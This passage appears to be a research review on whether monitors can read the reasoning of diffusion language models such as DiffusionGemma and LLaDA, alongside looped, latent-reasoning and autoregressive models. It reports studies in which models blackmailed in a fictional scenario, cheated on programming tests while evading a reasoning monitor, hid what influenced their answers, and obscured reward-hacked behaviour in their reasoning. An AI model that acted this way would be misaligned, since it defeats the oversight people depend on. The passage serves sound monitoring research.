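(96.7 − 55.6) − (33.6 − 42.0) = 49.5 percentage points

The benefit therefore came from the evidence, not from a second attempt. False evidence had an equally strong opposite effect. The models chose the planted wrong answer 90.0% of the time after the researchers masked both parts.

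This result shows that written reasoning can affect an answer even when the answer came first. A model that settles on an answer early may write reasoning to fit it, as LLaDA did with Devasier's forced verdicts. If the model then has to answer again, that reasoning can lead it to the same answer.

Old reasoning can also contain useful work. On a set of arithmetic problems where correct evidence had arrived at step 2, masking Dream's reasoning as well as its answer lowered accuracy from 64% to 38%. The model had only eight steps left to redo the work, which may explain some of the loss.

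The size of the effect depends heavily on how the model samples tokens. Most of these experiments used a temperature of 0, at which the model always writes its most likely token. On a separate set of 50 questions, the same calculation gave about 60 percentage points for Dream and LLaDA at a temperature of 0, but only 13.8 points at a temperature of 1, where the model chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities.

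### Free-form answers

Liao and Li repeated the experiment with 100 questions that had no answer options or suggested answer. The models wrote each answer in a 16-token space. The table also includes runs that started from an empty canvas with the correct evidence in the prompt.

| Model | Answer masked | Answer and reasoning masked | Started again with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 65% | 66% | 64% |
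| LLaDA | 8% | 54% | 57% |
| iLLaDA | 4% | 67% | 70% |

LLaDA and iLLaDA could use the evidence when they started again, but could almost never use it while their old reasoning was still on the canvas. For Dream, the old reasoning made hardly any difference except on the multiple-choice questions, where masking the reasoning as well as the answer raised accuracy from 64.7% to 97.3%.

The study doesn't establish why Dream behaved differently in the two formats. Dream's free-form reasoning may have contained little that conflicted with the new evidence, or the model may have given the evidence more weight. Either way, a monitor can't assume that a model relies on its reasoning in one format because it does so in another.

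### Swapping reasoning between runs

Masking shows that the old reasoning matters, but it does not show whether its content matters. To test this, Liao and Li copied reasoning from one run to another, using the same model and multiple-choice question for both. One run had received correct evidence at step 2 and the other false evidence. At step 24, they replaced the reasoning in one run with the reasoning from the other, masked the answer, and let the model answer again. They left the evidence on the canvas unchanged.

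As a control, they also shuffled the copied tokens, so that the canvas contained the same words in a meaningless order.

| Reasoning on the canvas | Accuracy with correct evidence | Accuracy with false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own | 70.4% | 29.1% |
| From the run with the opposite evidence | 54.0% | 48.2% |
| The same copied tokens, shuffled | 86.2% | 23.8% |
| None, so the model writes it again | 96.9% | 9.1% |

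Copying in reasoning from a run with false evidence made correct answers less common, while reasoning from a run with correct evidence made them more common. On average, the copied reasoning shifted answers towards the one it supported by 17.8 percentage points. Compared with the shuffled version, the shift was 28.3 points, so the effect depends on how the words are arranged, not just which words appear. As Liao and Li point out, shuffled text is also less fluent, and it may have had no effect on the models for that reason.

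When the researchers changed only the reasoning, the answer tended to change with it. This is more direct evidence that the reasoning affects the answer than a log of the order in which tokens appeared. Someone who reads the canvas at step 24 is therefore seeing text that can influence what the model writes next.

Even with correct evidence on the canvas from step 2, the models did much better when they rewrote their reasoning than when they kept the original. The original reasoning may have been worse because the sampler could commit the answer first and fill in the reasoning around it, whereas rewriting put the reasoning first.

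### Which words are responsible?

A monitor would find the record much more useful if it could pick out the few words that led to the answer. Liao and Li tried to find such words in 50 questions. With the answer masked, they masked each reasoning token in turn and measured the change in the model's probability for its earlier answer d:

score(j) = | log p(d | canvas) − log p(d | canvas with token j masked) |

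If masking a word lowers the answer's probability from 80% to 40%, that word's score is about 0.69. The researchers then masked the highest-scoring tokens along with the answer and checked whether the model could now use the correct evidence.

| What the researchers masked besides the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The top 16 of 64 reasoning tokens | 49% |
| The top 32 | 66% |
| The top 48 | 70% |
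| All 64 | 99% |

The scores carry some information, since masking the 32 highest-scoring tokens worked better than masking 32 at random, which gave about 49%. But even with three-quarters of the reasoning removed, the remaining 16 tokens were often enough to keep the model's answer the same.

One possible reason is that the reasoning repeats itself. If a name appears three times, masking any one occurrence may barely change the answer, so all three get low scores even though together they determine the answer. Liao and Li suggest that methods that score several tokens together might do better.

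They also tried a score that works in the other direction, measuring how much masking the answer changes the probability of each reasoning token. This score looked far more precise, with the top quarter of the tokens accounting for 97.3% of the total effect. Yet masking those tokens did no better than masking random ones. A display that highlighted them would look clear but mislead a monitor about why the model chose its answer.

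### Replacing DiffusionGemma's reasoning with random tokens

DiffusionGemma can replace its answer at any step before the canvas is done, unlike LLaDA, Dream and iLLaDA in these experiments. The researchers who repeated the experiments on its self-conditioning vectors in August 2026 also tested how much its answers depend on its reasoning.

In one experiment, researchers replaced some tokens in a chain of thought the model had written with random ones, then held the altered text in place on the canvas at every step while the model produced the answer again. They measured how often the answer changed, compared with runs in which they held the intact reasoning in place.

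The problems included trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic and chains of several operations. Three language models rated each problem's difficulty. The researchers also recorded when the answer settled in normal runs, meaning the step after which its tokens stopped changing.

On harder problems, damaging the reasoning changed the answer more often, and the answer settled later in normal runs. Similarly, when the answer depended little on the reasoning, the model's probabilities settled on the answer before the reasoning. Otherwise, the answer stayed uncertain until the reasoning had settled.

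This may be the most useful result of these experiments for inspection, because anyone with the denoising record can see when an answer settled. If the link holds more widely, a monitor could use that timing to judge how far to trust the reasoning, without running an experiment on each response. The result also fits the suggestion by Engels and colleagues that DiffusionGemma can correct an answer only while it is still uncertain about it.

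LLaDA showed a different pattern on competition maths. As the problems got harder, it was more likely to commit to an answer before most of its reasoning. LLaDA cannot revise an early guess, whereas DiffusionGemma can keep changing its answer. A rule based on when the answer appears would therefore need separate testing for each model and sampler.

The random tokens are also a milder disturbance for DiffusionGemma than for most models, because its canvas normally contains them. A random token therefore resembles a position the model hasn't filled in yet. The test mostly removes reasoning and doesn't insert false reasoning, so it can't show whether DiffusionGemma would follow a plausible mistake. If the self-conditioning vectors still carry the model's predictions for the damaged positions, the model could recover some of the missing words, which would make the reasoning seem less important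 than it is.

Difficulty could explain some of the link in another way. A model is usually less sure of its answers to hard problems, so almost any disturbance might change them. Doing the same amount of damage to text unrelated to the solution would help rule this out.

### Edits that the model wouldn't make itself

Forced changes can put a model in situations it would rarely reach on its own. LLaDA gave the right verdict on 86% of Devasier's claims, so it would not have chosen most of the forced verdicts. The 56% rate of rationalization applies to that forced situation and doesn't estimate how many of LLaDA's ordinary justifications are rationalizations.

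Work on autoregressive models suggests that such edits can be misleading. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where they often resorted to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, into the models' reasoning. Sentences written by people or taken from other chains of thought had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail.

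The researchers then had the model rewrite the sentence many times and kept versions that expressed the intended idea. These versions had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Sentences the model hadn't written often didn't fit the rest of its reasoning, and it ignored them or soon overrode them. Testing with such sentences can therefore make reasoning look less influential than it is.

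The same approach would work with diffusion models. A researcher could return to a saved canvas, let the model continue many times, and compare runs in which it wrote different reasoning. Liao and Li came closest to this, because they copied in reasoning that the same model had written for the same question. But that reasoning conflicted with the evidence on the canvas, which would be less likely in a normal run.

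The tests on LLaDA, Dream and iLLaDA also used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many of the outputs were short too, with about 48 tokens for Devasier's justifications and 64 for the reasoning on Liao and Li's HotpotQA questions. Devasier points out that the harm from delaying a verdict, found with two-sentence justifications, may not carry over to problems that need a long proof in which each step relies on the last. The DiffusionGemma test used a larger model and harder problems, but only a small set of them.

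### The missing autoregressive comparison

None of these experiments shows that answers depend more on the reasoning in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones. Devasier ran two autoregressive models on the same claims, but only to test whether they were more accurate giving the verdict or the justification first. Liao and Li acknowledge that autoregressive models can also get stuck on earlier conclusions.

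*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It tested 12 autoregressive models on 178 claims from AVeriTeC. Each model answered a list of yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gave a verdict. A fixed rule determined which verdict followed from the answers. On average, the models' verdicts followed the rule in about 72% of cases. The researchers then edited the answers and asked for a new verdict. The verdicts followed the rule both before and after the edit in only about 49% of cases.

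These models often kept a verdict that the edited answers no longer supported, whereas LLaDA's verdicts changed substantially with the justification. But the two results aren't comparable, because Somov and colleagues edited individual answers, while Devasier replaced the whole justification. The models Somov and colleagues tested also failed partly because they had trouble applying the rule. When they could pass the answers to a tool that applied it for them, most of the problem disappeared.

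Researchers can also swap reasoning in autoregressive models. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a misleading hint and gave parts of it to the same model without the hint. The more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 would allow a closer comparison, since they have the same origin. If damaging the reasoning changed Gemma 4's answers as often as DiffusionGemma's on the same problems, the link with difficulty would reflect the problems and not the diffusion process. Damaging the reasoning with plausible errors of the kind both models make would be a fairer test than using random tokens, because DiffusionGemma has learned to treat random tokens as noise and Gemma 4 hasn't.

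## Whether a monitor learns more from the trace

A monitor can't rerun every response with damaged reasoning to see whether the answer changes. It has only the trace it receives, so a practical test checks whether it can use that trace to predict something researchers already know. Guan and colleagues published a suite of such tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) and released 12 of the datasets. Engels and colleagues used these datasets to test DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, in what seems to be the closest matched comparison of a diffusion model with an autoregressive one.

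### Three kinds of test

In an intervention test, such as the hint tests described earlier, researchers change the prompt and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to work out from the response that the change influenced the model.

A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a physics problem that requires a particular theorem. A model that solves the problem must have used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find evidence of that method in the response.

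In an outcome-property test, the result shows what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes all the checks, the model must have subverted them. The monitor looks for signs of this in the reasoning.

### How the score works

The suite scores monitors by g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the plain form, which is the true positive rate (the share of real cases the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of other responses it does not flag). A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, because one of the two rates is zero.

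Intervention tests need a correction, because researchers can't tell from one response whether the hint caused the answer. Suppose a model answers the pens question 100 times without the teacher's note and 100 times with it. It answers 8 in 10 of the runs without the note and in 50 of the runs with it. About 10 of those 50 answers would probably have been 8 anyway, so the note accounts for a share q of them:

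q = (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.8

A good monitor therefore needs to flag only 80% of these 50 responses. *Value Leakage* (2026) writes the corrected rate as

corrected true positive rate = min(1, share flagged / q)

If the monitor flags 30 of the 50, the share is 0.6 and the corrected rate is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

The score counts false alarms separately for runs with and without the note. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 18 of the 50 runs in which the model saw the note but didn't answer 8, and none of the 100 runs without the note. The true negative rates are 0.64 and 1, and the score is

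g-mean² = 0.75 × √(0.64 × 1) = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60

The correction assumes the best case for the monitor, in which all 30 flagged responses are among the 40 that the note caused, giving a score of 75%. But the 30 could also include the 10 responses that would have been 8 anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 20 of the 40, or 50%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that collecting more samples doesn't necessarily remove this uncertainty, and proposes a second score that uses the lower figure.

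Guessing can also score well. If half of the hinted answers would have occurred without the hint, a monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5, compared with 0.25 under the plain formula.

Two models with the same combined score can differ in how many cases a monitor catches. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared models that were free to react to a nudge in the prompt with models explicitly told to act on it. With explicit instructions, the monitor's detection rate rose by 46, 11 and 42 percentage points in three settings, while the combined score rose by only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34. The monitor also flagged responses in which some models described the instruction in their reasoning but didn't follow it.

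### DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues gave the monitor each model's full response, including the chain of thought and the answer. They scored each dataset separately, with a 95% interval, and concluded that the two models are similarly monitorable. They could compare them on only 6 of the 12 datasets.

| Kind of test | Compared | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Hints in science and maths questions; hints in graduate-level science questions; the same science hints in cipher; a user's opinion that the author of an anecdote is in the wrong | Hints in competition maths; personal details in the model's memory of a user; an anecdote retold as the user's own; a user's opinion that the author is not in the wrong; a threat to delete the model if it shows dangerous knowledge |
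| Process | Theorems in competition maths; theorems in physics | None |
| Outcome-property | None | A chart-reading task with the chart missing |

The changes in the five excluded intervention datasets had little effect on at least one of the models. DiffusionGemma never produced a false claim that it had finished the chart task.

The six remaining datasets provide little evidence about serious misbehaviour. Three involve hints in exam questions, one involves deference to a user's opinion, and two check whether the model mentions a theorem. The tests for deliberate underperformance and for lying were among those that dropped out. With so few datasets, the comparison could also miss a modest difference between the models in either direction.

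The ciphered hints are the most relevant to hidden computation because a model has to decode them before it can use them. An autoregressive model may need to write the decoding down, but DiffusionGemma could in principle decode the hint on the canvas and then overwrite the working, as it did when it replaced the 3 with "Gold".

DiffusionGemma's chains of thought are shorter than Gemma 4's. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma might have scored higher than Gemma 4 at equal length. But DiffusionGemma could be writing less because it does some of its reasoning during the denoising steps. In that case, adjusting for length would hide part of the difference the test is meant to detect.

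A more serious limitation is that the responses ran over many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order. A result from one canvas can reach a later one only through finished text, which the monitor sees. The behaviours that distinguish diffusion, such as writing the conclusion first or replacing an intermediate result, happen within a single canvas. The comparison therefore mostly tested reasoning that passes from one finished canvas to the next, much as it does in an autoregressive model.

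Despite the similar scores, Engels and colleagues suspect that DiffusionGemma sometimes reasons in ways its text doesn't show. They say monitorability could be much lower when the whole chain of thought fits on one canvas.

### Giving the monitor the denoising record

The comparison shows that DiffusionGemma's finished text is about as useful to a monitor as Gemma 4's, at least on these tasks. The monitor never saw the denoising record, so the comparison doesn't test whether the record is more useful than the finished text. In June 2026, Engels and colleagues proposed an experiment to test this, but nobody appears to have published a result.

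One proposal is to filter out duplicates and candidates that resemble the final tokens, which would make the trace much shorter. But the filter might remove the most useful evidence, such as a change of answer from "8" to "7", because it may treat the two digits as similar.

The closest evidence comes from small detectors trained on numbers taken from the denoising steps. *DeMTS*, the detector for false or unsupported statements, reached an average AUROC of 0.873 on LLaDA and 0.874 on Dream, where 0.5 is chance. The best output-only methods averaged 0.601 and 0.665. This gap overstates the value of the trace, because *DeMTS* was trained on labelled examples of wrong answers and the output-only methods were not. When the researchers trained *DeMTS* on one set of questions and tested it on others, its average AUROC fell to 0.735.

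In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They trained simple probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a diffusion model's internal activations. One probe used only the last denoising step, and another used the average over all steps. The table shows the results for LLaDA as F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 100.

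| Training prompts | Test prompts | Last step | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 76.0 | 77.2 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| WildGuardMix | OpenAI-Moderation | 66.4 | 63.9 |

The earlier steps usually helped a little. When the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, using all the steps changed the score by between −0.5 and +3.3 points across four diffusion models. Using all the steps made the LLaDA probe worse on the OpenAI-Moderation prompts, which came from a different source than the training data.

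These probes classify the user's prompt, not the model's reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a monitor could learn from the record why a model gave its answer. A probe could also succeed by picking up information that was already in the prompt. Fatima showed this in *When Depth Adds Nothing* with a tiny model that runs its layers repeatedly. Probes detected the target perfectly at every repetition, but so did a probe given only the input. A test of the denoising record needs the same kind of control to show that the intermediate steps contain information the monitor couldn't get from the prompt and the finished text.

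### What it costs to read every step

Engels and colleagues point out that using the candidates from every step would make the monitor's input much longer and therefore more expensive. A response of about 1,000 tokens fills four canvases, or 1,024 positions. The table gives the number of tokens a monitor would read, not counting the probabilities.

| What the monitor reads | 12 steps per canvas | 48 steps per canvas |
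|---|---|---|
| Finished text | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Top candidate at every position and step | 12,288 | 49,152 |
| Top 8 candidates at every position and step | 98,304 | 393,216 |

Much of this would be repetition, because a settled position keeps the same top candidate from step to step. A developer could list only the changes, or only candidates above a probability cutoff. Listing only the changes would preserve a switch from "8" to "7" using little text, but neither method would necessarily preserve a gradual shift among unlikely candidates, such as the one that preceded the palindrome.

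A monitor can also screen every response using little compute and examine only some of them closely. Liu and colleagues do this with two probes. The simple one scores every denoising step, and they count the "hesitation steps", where its score falls close to the boundary between safe and harmful. The simple probe's F1 score was 10 to 14 points lower on runs with at least one hesitation step, so these steps are a useful warning that its classification may be wrong. When there are too many, a larger probe examines that part of the run and classifies the response instead.

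For LLaDA on WildGuardMix, this raised F1 from 87.9, the best score of any single probe, to 89.5. The two probes together use fewer than a million parameters on average, so they add negligible computation compared with running the model. A text monitor with a billion parameters did about equally well after training on the same data, but it did better on unfamiliar prompts. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored 80.4 on ToxicChat, while the probes scored 71.6 to 75.3.

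A similar arrangement could make the record practical to use. Probes would screen every run, and a language model would read the full record only for the few that looked suspicious. Liu and colleagues note that some monitors for autoregressive models already pass uncertain cases from a probe to a language model. But if the probes confidently clear a run they should have flagged, the language model never reads its record. Liu and colleagues also warn that an attacker could craft inputs that keep hesitation low.

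### Models that loop before each token

Looped models also do extra computation between readable tokens, because they run the same layers several times before writing each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tests whether this makes written reasoning less informative.

The experiments used two small models from the Ouro family, in which researchers can change the number of loops without retraining. The larger model has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so each token passes through the equivalent of 192 layers, or 384 with eight loops.

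The tests use eight tasks from the MonitorBench benchmark. In five, the prompt presents the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it includes a condition the model should take into account. The score is the same corrected true positive rate as in the pens example, but with no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. These figures therefore can't be compared with those for DiffusionGemma.

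Some prompts also asked the models to hide what had influenced their answers. The table gives the average score, over the eight tasks, of a monitor that read only the chain of thought.

| Condition | Larger model, 4 loops | Larger model, 8 loops | Smaller model, 4 loops | Smaller model, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 72.2% | 71.9% | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| Request to hide the influence | 64.3% | 59.6% | 63.4% | 57.5% |
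| Request to hide it from a monitor | 68.8% | 62.4% | 69.3% | 64.6% |

Doubling the loops made little difference with ordinary prompts, but it lowered the average score by about five or six points when the models had been asked to hide something. Most of the drop came from logic, science and engineering questions. Under the first kind of request, the smaller model's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles but rose from 39.4% to 59.3% on health questions.

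Wang and colleagues found no significant link between these changes and changes in the models' accuracy or the length of their reasoning. In one example, the model repeatedly cited the user's guess when run with four loops, used it as a check with six, and didn't mention it with eight.

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. It averaged 81.4% with ordinary prompts, while the others ranged from 66.1% to 76.9%. So a looped design doesn't have to make a model harder to monitor, though these models also differ in training and ability. They cite a September 2026 post by Kuhn and colleagues, which reports that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

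In the Ouro experiment, the effect of extra computation appeared mainly when the prompt asked the model to hide something. None of the six datasets in the DiffusionGemma comparison includes such a request, which suggests a gap in the evidence. Researchers could run a similar experiment on DiffusionGemma by changing the number of denoising steps per canvas while keeping the weights fixed.

### Models that reason in vectors

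Latent chain-of-thought models go further and replace written reasoning with a short series of vectors. They are closer to what DiffusionGemma would be if nobody could read what passes between its steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared two such models, CODI and SIM-CoT, with models that wrote out their reasoning and models that answered directly. All came from the same one-billion-parameter model.

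The hint was always the correct answer, which a user offered as a guess. The monitor had to tell whether the model gave this answer because of the hint or would have given it anyway. Because the models didn't reliably follow hints at first, the researchers trained them to do so.

The study tested monitors that read either the model's text or a rough translation of the vectors into words, as well as probes on the activations at the answer. The table gives the average AUROC on questions from datasets not used in training the monitors.

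| Model | Maths, text | Maths, probe | General questions, text | General questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI, with translated vectors | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, with translated vectors | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The task affected the monitors' performance more than the form of the reasoning did. Monitors did fairly well on maths for every model and much worse on general questions for most models. On maths, they did nearly as well with the model that wrote no reasoning as with the one that did. One possible reason is that the model without reasoning solves few maths problems unaided, so a correct answer alone suggests that it used the hint.

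On the maths dataset the monitors had trained on, written reasoning gave them a clear advantage over reading the answer alone. Translating the vectors closed this gap, because the translations often contained numbers from the calculation. On general questions, the translations were mostly unreadable and didn't help. This suggests a denoising record would be most useful on tasks where the intermediate results are specific and easy to check.

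Ferreira and colleagues traced much of the advantage of written reasoning to contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. On maths problems, the answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time when the hint had changed the answer, and 4% of the time otherwise. On general questions, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and 7% of the others. When they created more contradictions by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions, the monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

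These results come from one small model that had learned in training to follow hints, so the exact rates may not carry over. But they identify a signal that diffusion could weaken, which is a contradiction between the written calculation and the answer. An autoregressive model that has written "12 - 5 = 7" and then answers 8 leaves the contradiction in its text. A diffusion model can fit its calculation to the answer, as LLaDA did with the price of the glasses, or later change the 7 if its sampler allows revision. The finished text would then look consistent, but the denoising record would still show that the answer came first or that the 7 had been there. Hint tests on maths problems that fit on one canvas would therefore be a good way to find out whether the record helps a monitor.

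## What training does to readability

The monitoring results for DiffusionGemma cover one model as its developers released it. Further training could change how the model uses its canvas, especially reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers however the model reached them. Most of the evidence about the effects of training comes from autoregressive models, whose reasoning has become less informative after some kinds of training and more informative after others.

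### Why a reward for the answer leaves the reasoning free

Suppose a model reads a question q, writes reasoning z and then gives an answer a. Training on outcomes maximizes the average reward

J = E[ r(q, a) ], with z drawn from p(z | q) and a drawn from p(a | q, z)

The reward r depends only on the question and the answer, so two pieces of reasoning that lead to the right answer equally often get the same average reward. In the pens example, "3 boxes of 4 is 12, and 12 - 5 = 7" gets no more reward on average than "box box 12 drop 7" if both lead to 7 in 95% of runs. If the second version led to 7 slightly more often, training would favour it.

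Reasoning usually stays readable because the model learned from ordinary text before this training began. Many developers also penalize the model for moving too far from its original probabilities.

Diffusion puts less pressure on a model to write grammatically, because a canvas can hold fragments in any order. LLaDA never changes a committed token, so its canvases can't become much stranger than its finished text. A sampler that revises tokens doesn't have this limit, so it could write a token that is useful to the model but meaningless to a reader, then replace it at the next step. Ordinary diffusion training discourages this, but a reward for the whole run, like the one Huang and colleagues used, does not.

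### Illegible and unused reasoning in autoregressive models

DeepSeek's developers found that reinforcement learning led their R1 model to mix languages in its reasoning. They added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Anthropic found illegible reasoning in a few of its reinforcement-learning environments over long runs, but little sign of deceptive actions, according to a passage quoted in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, a blog post about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

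It isn't clear how typical such cases are. In *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online discussion of reasoning text, one participant says that almost all transcripts from OpenAI's o3 contain some strange wording. Another doubts that o3 is a good guide to what future reinforcement learning will produce.

Reasoning can also remain readable but stop affecting the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. They cut the reasoning short at each token and measured how much this changed the probability of the final answer. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and had a second model guess it from what remained, once with the question and once without. If the two guesses matched, they counted the reasoning as sufficient on its own.

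In the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, the reasoning's effect on the answer fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. The reward did not favor keeping written reasoning that the model didn't need.

Tasks with sufficient reasoning before training tended to have it afterwards too (a rank correlation of 0.62). For eight tasks with very low scores, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a few worked explanations from a stronger model. With 64 examples per task, sufficiency reached about 0.65 after reinforcement learning, compared with less than 0.1 without the examples.

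A flawed reward can make the reasoning differ even more from the output. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) deliberately rewarded three models for the wrong behaviour. The models learned to exceed a stated word limit, to prefer responses from Gemini to equally good ones from Claude, or to write code that passed some tests and failed others. On the first two tasks, they did this at least 93% of the time.

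The models' reasoning mostly continued to discuss the task in the prompt. One model wrote about staying within the word limit, then produced responses up to three times too long. A monitor that saw the prompt and the reasoning, but not the response, flagged only 18% of the bad outputs. That figure understates how easy the overlong responses are to catch, because anyone who had the response could count its words. The bias towards Gemini would be harder to spot in a single response.

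Outcome rewards don't always have this effect. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable even when monitorability isn't rewarded.

Comparisons of finished models also give mixed results. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models parts of the reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weak models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning ranked 11th for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for usefulness. More accurate models tended to write slightly less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). The models differ in many ways besides their reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

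### Penalizing the reasoning itself

Developers could try to prevent bad behaviour by lowering the reward whenever a monitor finds signs of it in the reasoning. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that this can teach a model to keep misbehaving while making it harder to see in the reasoning. The penalty applies to what the monitor detects, so a model can avoid it by changing its behaviour or its description of that behaviour.

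Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deliberately reproduced the problem by training a 7-billion-parameter model to pass programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model cheated on 86.3% of the programming problems, and a monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating.

Milder or accidental pressure may do less damage. OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability, and it aims to avoid such pressure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the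 incident would otherwise have caused.

Developers can penalize more text in a diffusion model, because they could apply a monitor to every draft as well as to the finished text. If penalizing drafts had the same effect as penalizing reasoning text in autoregressive models, the denoising record would become less useful to inspect. Developers who want to use the record for monitoring therefore have a reason to leave it out of the reward.

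### The closest measurement on a diffusion model

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, compared two ways of training LLaDA. The existing method, diffu-GRPO, rewards only the final output. They found that models trained this way often generate repetitive or empty sentences during denoising and settle on the answer at the end.

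Their own method adds a reward for useful intermediate canvases. It takes a canvas from partway through a run, has the model complete it, and compares the results with runs that start from an empty canvas:

process reward = accuracy from the intermediate canvas − accuracy from the empty canvas

If the model solves a problem in half of its runs from an empty canvas and in five of six from the intermediate one, the process reward is about 0.33. The method adds this reward only to runs that score above average on the ordinary reward, so a promising canvas can't make up for a wrong answer.

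The reasoning was tested by asking GPT-5 whether a user could reach the final answer by following the finished text step by step. A substantially larger share of responses passed with the process reward than with diffu-GRPO, on both GSM8K and the Countdown number puzzles. On Countdown, the process reward also made the model much more accurate, which could explain part of the higher pass rate. That explanation is weaker for GSM8K, where the two methods' accuracies were within 2.4 percentage points of each other.

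Xie and colleagues also stopped runs at various steps and had the model fill in all the remaining positions at once. The table shows how often the answer was correct on a canvas of 128 positions.

| Stopped at step | Countdown, diffu-GRPO | Countdown, process reward | GSM8K, diffu-GRPO | GSM8K, process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 16.9% |
| 32 | 6.6% | 27.3% | 24.3% | 30.9% |
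| 48 | 19.5% | 37.1% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| 64 (complete) | 33.2% | 51.6% | 72.6% | 72.9% |

Halfway through a Countdown run, the canvases from the new method were far more useful to the model. They weren't necessarily more readable to a person, because the reward depends only on whether the model can finish correctly. A canvas that already contained the right answer would also score well, so the method could encourage the model to answer early and write the explanation afterwards.

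The study is only weak evidence that outcome rewards make diffusion reasoning worse. In its examples, the original LLaDA also wrote poor reasoning, so the problem may predate the reinforcement learning. GPT-5 judged only the finished text, and nobody tested whether people or monitors could follow the intermediate canvases.

Xie and colleagues also tried using a separate model that scores reasoning steps to reward the canvases. On competition maths, the scores rose throughout training while accuracy fell. The scoring model was trained on complete, ordered reasoning, which may be why it was easy to exploit with partly masked text. A reward for readable canvases could fail in the same way if it relied on a judge of ordinary prose.

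### Why DiffusionGemma may be a favourable case

DiffusionGemma's developers made it from Gemma 4, which had already learned to write and reason in ordinary language. Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that a good starting point can help reasoning stay informative through later training, but those results come from autoregressive models.

The self-conditioning vectors are also easier to read because each one is a blend of token vectors. If the model could pass any vector to the next step, those vectors would not have to correspond to words.

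Further training could teach the model to use a small probability on an unrelated word as a private signal. The vector would still be an average of tokens, but a reader would misunderstand it. Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the vectors harder to read, and they want developers to keep repeating the team's tests on new models. For instance, if a later version lost accuracy when researchers removed tokens below 3% probability, it would probably be using information that the current version doesn't need.

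### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues, who trained the evasive programming model, also developed a way to make reasoning more informative. They have the model write several chains of thought for the same prompt, then compare how well each one predicts its own output. For chain zᵢ and output oᵢ, the reward is

rᵢ = (1/length of oᵢ) × [ log p(oᵢ | prompt, zᵢ) − log(average of p(oᵢ | prompt, zₖ) over all the chains) ]

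Suppose the output is the single token "7". It has a probability of 90% after its own chain of thought and 10% after each of three others. The average is 30%, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If "7" were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would carry no information about the answer beyond what the prompt already provides.

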